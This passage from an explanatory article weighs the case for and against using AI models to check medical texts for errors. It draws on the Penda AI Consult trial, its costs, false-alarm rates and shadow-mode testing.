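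These rates come from a test prompt that asks for a single verdict, and a conversation could work better. A chatbot might explain that its objection is minor, or the reader could ask which sentence is wrong and check it against a reliable source. All the user studies above involved clinicians, so they can't show how often lay readers would ask and check.

### The case for using an imperfect checker

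Model checks should be compared with current practice, in which many medical texts get no second reader. The 14 errors that Kim and colleagues found were in reports listed as error-free in a hospital database. Doctors miss errors too, both in MEDEC and in AI-drafted messages. A checker that misses a third of the errors still catches the rest, which would otherwise have gone out.

It is also cheap. AI Consult cost about four cents per patient in the randomised trial, less than the 15 cents per patient saved on antibiotics in the AI group. That comparison leaves out the cost of building and running the system.

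One good alert can matter a great deal to an individual patient. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi heard an unusual sound through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. One case can't show how often this happens, but a trial of 9,000 patients could easily fail to measure this kind of benefit.

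Clinicians may also learn from a checker. At the start of Penda's first study, 45% of visits in the AI group triggered a red warning at the first check. By the end, that share had fallen to 35%, while the rate among officers who couldn't see the warnings stayed between 45% and 50%. Officers who saw the warnings seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out.

### The case against

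The main objection is that catching errors in a text matters only if it helps patients, and the one large trial that followed patients found no clear improvement in their health. The tool it tested did improve records and treatment plans, which may eventually help patients, but this has not yet been shown.

A checker also takes attention away from other work. At 1% prevalence, a reviewer using GPT-4.1 would dismiss about 36 false alarms for every real error. Staying alert through so many false alarms would be hard, and a reviewer who stopped paying attention would miss real errors too. The hospital might then be worse off than before, especially if it had cut back on ordinary proofreading because it was relying on the checker.

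Good results in one place may not transfer to another. Penda spent months adjusting the prompts, thresholds and speed of its tool, and its managers followed up with individual clinicians. A hospital that simply connected a model to its records system could get many more false alarms and much less benefit.

Hospitals and publishers can test for most of these problems before anyone depends on the checker. Penda built AI Consult with a "shadow mode", in which the model checks real records but nobody sees its warnings. A publisher could do the same with a few thousand of its own articles, then have experts read all the flagged texts and a random sample of the rest. The flagged texts would show how often a flag is right, and the sample would give an estimate of how many errors the checker misses, which Kim and colleagues' study could not provide.
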